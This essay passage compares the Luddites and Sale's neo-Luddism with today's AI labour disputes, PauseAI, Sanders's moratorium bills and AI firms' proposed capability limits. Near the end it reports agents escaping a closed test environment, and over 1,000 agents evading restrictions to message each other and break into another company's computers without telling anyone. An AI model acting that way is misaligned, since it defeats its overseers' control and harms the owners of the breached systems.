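Some people have also attacked machines. In February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco set fire to one of Google's driverless taxis while onlookers cheered. The fire reminded Knox (2024) of the assaults on the mills, in *If Only the Luddites had Won*, a review of Merchant's book for an anarchist magazine. The media theorist Rushkoff, in *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?*, admitted to feeling some glee as well as horror. Sale also smashed a computer in front of an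 audience, but he explained himself first, while the crowd presented no demands. *The Luddites Were Right* (2021), in Current Affairs, describes an incident closer to Nottingham in 1811. In 2013, delivery workers at three hospitals used baseball bats to beat the robots that threatened to replace them, and shut some of the robots in basements.

### Lifestyle or politics

Discourse Magazine's *What We Can Learn From the Luddites* (2024), by a writer of the Luddite clubs' generation, is the most thorough objection to the revival. It is favourable to Merchant's history but wary of using it as a "usable past". It argues that placing today's struggles in one long line of resistance is inspiring but can hide how much more complicated the present is. It admires the self-denial of New York's teenage Luddite Club but points out that this changes no law, and it warns that neo-Luddism could easily become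 a "historically chic form of lifestyle consumerism". It also sees little prospect of an alliance between left-wing Luddites and conservatives like the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, who published a "neo-Luddite" complaint about the internet in the 1990s.

The charge of lifestyle consumerism is sound about the clubs but weaker against Merchant. Discourse Magazine says a serious neo-Luddite politics would need labour protections, minimum wages, copyright rules to restrain language models, and antitrust action. Merchant and Brookings want much the same. Merchant favours a slow remedy, union organising. He told Bateman that he had no manifesto and that the place to start was to get more workers into unions. He cited the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at *Politico*. Its contract requires management to give notice before introducing AI that would seriously affect their work, and to discuss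 it with them. According to Merchant, management broke the clause and the union took the matter to the authorities.

Critics on the right and left doubt, for opposite reasons, that Merchant's book addresses the underlying problem. Robert Bellafiore, reviewing it for the Washington Free Beacon, thinks Merchant's call for a Luddite-style uprising unpromising, since the original uprising lost. But he also concludes from that defeat that mechanization did not prevail simply because progress is unstoppable, since the government sent thousands of troops to decide the contest. In *The Attenuated Politics of Popular Luddism*, published in the socialist *Monthly Review*, Allison (2024) finds the history compelling but asks whether its lessons can even be applied under capitalism.

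Bateman raised the more awkward problem that consumers have interests too. He would be delighted to have a good translation device, because human interpreters are expensive and hard to schedule. He loves his neighbourhood grocery co-operative, which pays its staff properly, but he increasingly shops at a cheaper supermarket. Merchant answered that AI does no harm where it opens up a new market, as when a tourist in Japan uses it to read a menu. Where it competes with existing workers, he wanted some balance between their interests and those of consumers, but admitted that he did not know what it should be. Bateman's objection is a version of Mokyr's earlier reply to Sale, that cheap cloth was good for everybody who bought it, and Merchant has not fully answered it.

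### Do the displaced complain?

Mokyr's other objection in Reason, that the people complaining about technology were not the ones it had hurt, is much weaker today. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023. Pay and staffing were the larger issues, but the writers also demanded limits on AI. Under the contract they won, studios may not require writers to use AI or treat AI output as a writer's work when assigning credit, but writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

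Merchant recommends almost exactly this settlement. The writers left the technology in place and bargained over who could decide to use it. They also acted before AI had replaced many of them, and they had a union that could stop production, a power that freelance illustrators lack.

The investor David Friedberg, quoted by NPR, calls the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". Sale took the opposite view. The evidence published in 2026 on whether AI is removing jobs overall is mixed and supports neither of them.

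*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen further in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but it could detect no drop in the total number of people employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad sign that AI had cut hiring substantially, and that young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations barely exposed to AI.

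The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for everything that has happened to young workers since ChatGPT appeared. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of machinery from other causes in the Luddites' case. In December 1811 a London newspaper reported that machinery had put 20,000 Nottingham textile workers out of work, according to The New Yorker's *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.* But Merchant told Bateman that a major cause of the uprisings was a wartime embargo that had stopped textile exports to the United States.

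The French figures do not show the clear fall in total employment that should have appeared by now if machines simply removed jobs, as Sale believed. They cover only a few years of a technology that is still improving quickly, so they can't rule out larger losses later. They are also weak evidence on Merchant's claim, because a translator who now corrects machine output for half the money still counts as employed, and staff headcounts leave out most freelancers.

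The Stanford and French findings suggest a kind of loss that neither Sale nor Merchant has much of an answer to. An employer can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone. The dockers' union similarly protected its existing members while the workforce shrank. A union contract can give a journalist notice of a new AI system, but it does little for a graduate the newspaper never hires.

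## Neo-Luddism compared with campaigns to pause AI

Campaigners for an AI pause want a law that halts or limits the development of more capable AI until developers meet stated safety conditions. Their main reason is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a law might also protect graduates who haven't been hired, whom a union can't bargain for. In February 2024 *The Guardian* ran a feature on "neo-luddites warning of an AI apocalypse", which applied the label to both Eliezer Yudkowsky and people who criticise technology for what it does to workers.

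The Luddite label suits the workers' advocates better than it suits Yudkowsky. Molly Crabapple, an artist who helped organise a 2023 open letter urging publishers to restrict AI illustrations, defends the Luddites. *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance* (Nichols, 2026) quotes her as saying that the stereotype of a stupid worker smashing machines "was concocted by bosses". Yudkowsky, by contrast, founded an institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He turned against building it because he came to think that nobody knew how to make it safe.

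Some writers deliberately join the two concerns. In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, Skidelsky (2024) argued that regulation was not enough and that "neo-Luddism and redistribution" would give the public a vocabulary for dealing with AI's threats, including extinction. He recommends the name of Sale's movement but does not mention Sale in the piece.

### Sale and PauseAI

The clearest comparison is with PauseAI, a volunteer movement that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *FAQ* doesn't use the word "Luddite", but it answers the question "Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?" It says that most members "consider themselves techno-optimists", and that many are "gadget lovers" who were excited about AI and found it hard to accept that it might be an existential risk. Sale, by contrast, doubted even simple technology, and answered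 "Perhaps" when asked whether the world would be better off without the bicycle.

Sale opposed industrial civilisation as a whole. PauseAI opposes only the development of the most powerful general-purpose systems, and its FAQ says that almost all existing AI would stay legal. But the FAQ dates from the time of GPT-4, which the group did not regard as an existential threat. Models have become far more capable since then, so a limit that seemed distant in 2023 may now affect products that people use every day.

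The harms also differ. Sale thought the damage was already under way and the collapse certain. PauseAI fears a harm that hasn't happened yet and may never happen. It cites estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome that range from 2 to 97 per cent among AI safety researchers, while AI researchers in general give a median of 5 per cent. It says only that superintelligence might take months or decades. A few years without a catastrophe would therefore be much weaker evidence against these estimates than they were against Sale's certain collapse.

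Sale looked forward to the catastrophe he predicted because he hoped its survivors would build small communities. The human extinction that pause campaigners predict would leave no survivors, so they have every reason to hope they are wrong.

It also explains why Sale and the pause campaigns want such different remedies. Sale thought the state would always defend industrialism, and he put his hopes in local resistance and whatever came after. PauseAI lobbies governments for an international treaty with enough enforcement to make China sign it too. PauseAI US, a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, also wants a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. Such a treaty would give governments a great deal of control over chips and data centres, which is hard to reconcile with Sale's preference for the human scale.

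PauseAI would lift its ban once people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control, whereas Sale set no conditions under which industrialism could resume. PauseAI intends its halt to be temporary, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable general system is safe, so a pause that waits for such a proof could last for decades. Scientists lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but some other moratoriums have become indefinite bans.

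PauseAI is stricter about methods than Sale was in his book. It commits to peaceful protest and gives a practical reason: it knows of no evidence that protests backfire unless they are violent. Sale similarly wrote that the Luddites lost support when they began attacking people. In April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman, Fortune (2026) reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server and that another group, Stop AI, faced renewed scrutiny for its direct actions against OpenAI. Activity on a chat server is weak evidence about an organisation's methods, though Sale also had to explain how he differed from a violent man who shared many of his views.

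Yudkowsky has accepted one kind of machine-breaking. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He was proposing action by states under an agreement, not by his readers, whereas the Luddites broke machines that the state sent soldiers to protect in 1812.

### Where they are alike

There is still a reasonable case for the comparison. PauseAI argues in its FAQ that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] is not inevitable" because building it requires highly paid engineers, an unrestricted supply of complex hardware and a public that lets companies gamble. Sale also denied that any technology was inevitable when he praised the Amish for deciding which devices to keep. He thought collapse was inevitable, however, which pause campaigners deny.

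Both also want the public to have a say before a technology arrives. Sale called for citizens to be able to assess and reject inventions, and PauseAI calls for democratic control of the most powerful AI. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, comes even closer to the neo-Luddites of the 1990s. She told Shaastra, an Indian science magazine, that technology is "not neutral by default", because people with resources and power develop it and it can reinforce their position. Glendinning made much the same argument in her 1990 manifesto. Da Rui also credited AI with improving medicine, helping scientific discovery and easing drudgery, benefits that Sale would probably have called "nuggets of the contrary".

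Few of the campaigners have lost anything to AI, so by Mokyr's division they are, like Sale, ideologues rather than victims. This is a weak objection to people who warn of extinction, because they have to object before it happens. PauseAI US has also attracted people with more immediate grievances, including artists worried about copyright and actors worried about digital copies of themselves.

Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, traces AI warnings to two books which argue that collapse follows from the way societies grow. He mentions neither Sale nor the Luddites. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of population, industry, pollution, food and resources, and projected a sudden decline within a hundred years. Doubling the natural resources in the model made the population fall sooner, because pollution grew unchecked. In the second book, published in 1988, the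 anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, that each addition takes more resources and achieves less, and that they eventually can't absorb a war or a bad harvest that they would once have survived.

Butterick asks whether AI is a new risk or only a form of the one these books foretold. Sale fits this tradition easily, since he too expected industrial society to collapse from its own excesses. The argument for a pause fits less well. Tainter attributes collapse to complexity in general, so leaving one machine unbuilt, as PauseAI proposes, could not prevent it. But Tainter does raise a difficulty for the campaigners, because he thought it irrational for a nation to slow its own growth when its rivals would then dominate it. PauseAI answers that the pause should be international, which solves the problem only if the rivals sign an agreement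 and can check that the others comply.

### Is AI an exception?

Pause campaigners usually say that they support technology, with AI as the single exception. Some opponents of a pause reply that this exception will grow to cover nearly everything. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth rates at least tenfold. AI would then account for most innovation and most improvements in living standards, and stopping it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. On this argument, a campaigner who supports other technology could still bring about much of what Sale wanted without sharing any of his opinions.

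The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. If the basic intelligence of AI stopped improving in 2027, companies would still have years of work putting it to use, for example in robots. Limits on chips, a common proposal for enforcing a pause, would slow the robots too, so the pause would still have an economic cost. But the growth models assume that people remain in control of the AI, or at least survive it, which the campaigners doubt.

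The same opponents also deny that a threat to the whole world is new. They argue that farming wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, whose members could reasonably have seen it as the end of the world, but humanity continued and people now are glad it happened. In their view, AI might likewise end the world as people know it and open a larger one in which most minds are digital.

Sale would have agreed with half of this, as he mourned the way of life that the mills destroyed. But he thought the exchange was a bad one, and the example of the hunter-gatherers hardly proves him wrong, because the people who are glad of farming are not the people it wiped out. Nor does the example give the next group a reason to accept being replaced. If humans died out, only the AIs would be left to approve of the exchange, so the argument depends on counting them as successors whose lives make up for the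 loss. The argument gives anyone who rejects that view no reason to accept a risk of extinction.

Readers of Transformer, a publication about AI, made the opposite case in comments on an article about past backlashes against technology. One argued that scribes and weavers lost their trades but could find a place in the new economy, whereas AI takes over analysis and writing, along with the jobs displaced workers might have moved to. Another coined "Ad Normalis fallacy" for the belief that an invention must be harmless because people once feared an older one and then got used to it. The comments mention the Luddites but not Sale.

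The point about thinking is a good reason to distrust comparisons with the loom, though it concerns work more than extinction. It doesn't answer the argument from growth, because both assume an AI that could do most human thinking. Such an AI would leave displaced workers with few other jobs to take, and it would also make a pause extremely expensive. The remaining dispute is over who would receive the gains and whether anybody could control the system.

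### Bernie Sanders, "not a Luddite"

The proposals of Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, reflect concerns about both work and extinction. On 16 December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on building data centres, probably the first member of Congress to do so. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he cited AI's effects on employment and on children's development.

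Sanders's opponents used "Luddite" as an insult. Nichols reports that *The Washington Post* said a ban "would make the Luddites look good". A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had already called a warning from Sanders and Democratic Senate staff about 100 million lost jobs "Luddite legerdemain". Sanders responded, "I am not a Luddite." In February 2026, when Denver announced its own moratorium, he recalled in his office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had thought his proposal "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea". "Well, not anymore", he added. He rejected the label without disputing what the word meant.

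Nichols answered in *The Nation* in April that "there's no shame in being a Luddite". He meant someone who carries on the tradition of refusing technologies that capitalists impose on workers. This is close to Merchant's reading, and he quotes Merchant in support. Nichols has written a book with Sanders, so he is hardly neutral. He says that activists have looked to the Luddites since the 1950s, on issues from nuclear weapons to the internet, but he doesn't mention Sale, whose lessons from the Luddites *The Nation* published in 1995.

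By then Sanders had given three reasons for a moratorium. In his February statement, he agreed with local officials that data centres would strain land and water and raise electricity costs, said he expected AI to eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and cited experts who feared that it would escape human control. The bill he announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez addressed all three. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says that construction would stop until safeguards ensured that AI was safe, including for "the future of humanity", that workers shared in the economic gains, and that data centres did not raise utility bills or destroy the environment. Merchant, Yudkowsky and Sale could each have supported part of it.

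Putting these demands in one bill helps build a coalition, but it makes the moratorium hard to end. A government could meet the condition on electricity prices and still be far from meeting the one on safety. The moratorium also controls AI only indirectly, since companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

Sanders's next proposal dealt with the models themselves. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), he described an incident in which OpenAI gave its AI agents a series of very difficult tasks and meant to keep them off the internet. More than 1,000 agents got around the restrictions, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into another company's computers, and none of them alerted a human. Whereas Sale had pointed to damage that industry did while working as its owners intended, Sanders described machines doing what their owners had tried to prevent.

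The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published by Sanders's office, sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison and has the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would make it a crime to build such a machine, whereas the Luddites were prosecuted for breaking machines. The bill's summary does not mention jobs, the main subject of the quarrel over data centres.

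The permanent ban puts Sanders closer to Sale than PauseAI is. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed the bill because a permanent ban "goes too far" (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). The bill's definition of superintelligence is also a problem, because it covers systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is fair on the summary's wording, because a system that only equals people would count as superintelligent.

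Sanders is nothing like Sale in temperament, though. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in a Senate speech in December, Sanders said he expected people to call him "anti-innovation, anti-progress". He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Sale never offered Kelly an argument of that kind, which requires only that the danger be likely enough to outweigh the ban's drawbacks and would still hold if the danger turned out to have been small.

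### Limits from the builders

It is much harder to call OpenAI's leaders Luddites. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than lose human control of the future. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

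On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment. Landymore also mocks Altman for worrying about a pace he helps set.

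The mockery is partly fair, since OpenAI could slow down without waiting for anyone. OpenAI says it did so in September, "at a real competitive cost", when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. It argues that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind careless ones, which is Tainter's difficulty on a smaller scale. Such rules would also benefit a company that is already ahead.

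Altman and Brockman, like pause campaigners and Sale, believe that people can decide not to build a machine, but they share little else with Sale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and treats the limits as a way of doing that safely. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not, whereas under Sanders's bill the people responsible could go to prison.
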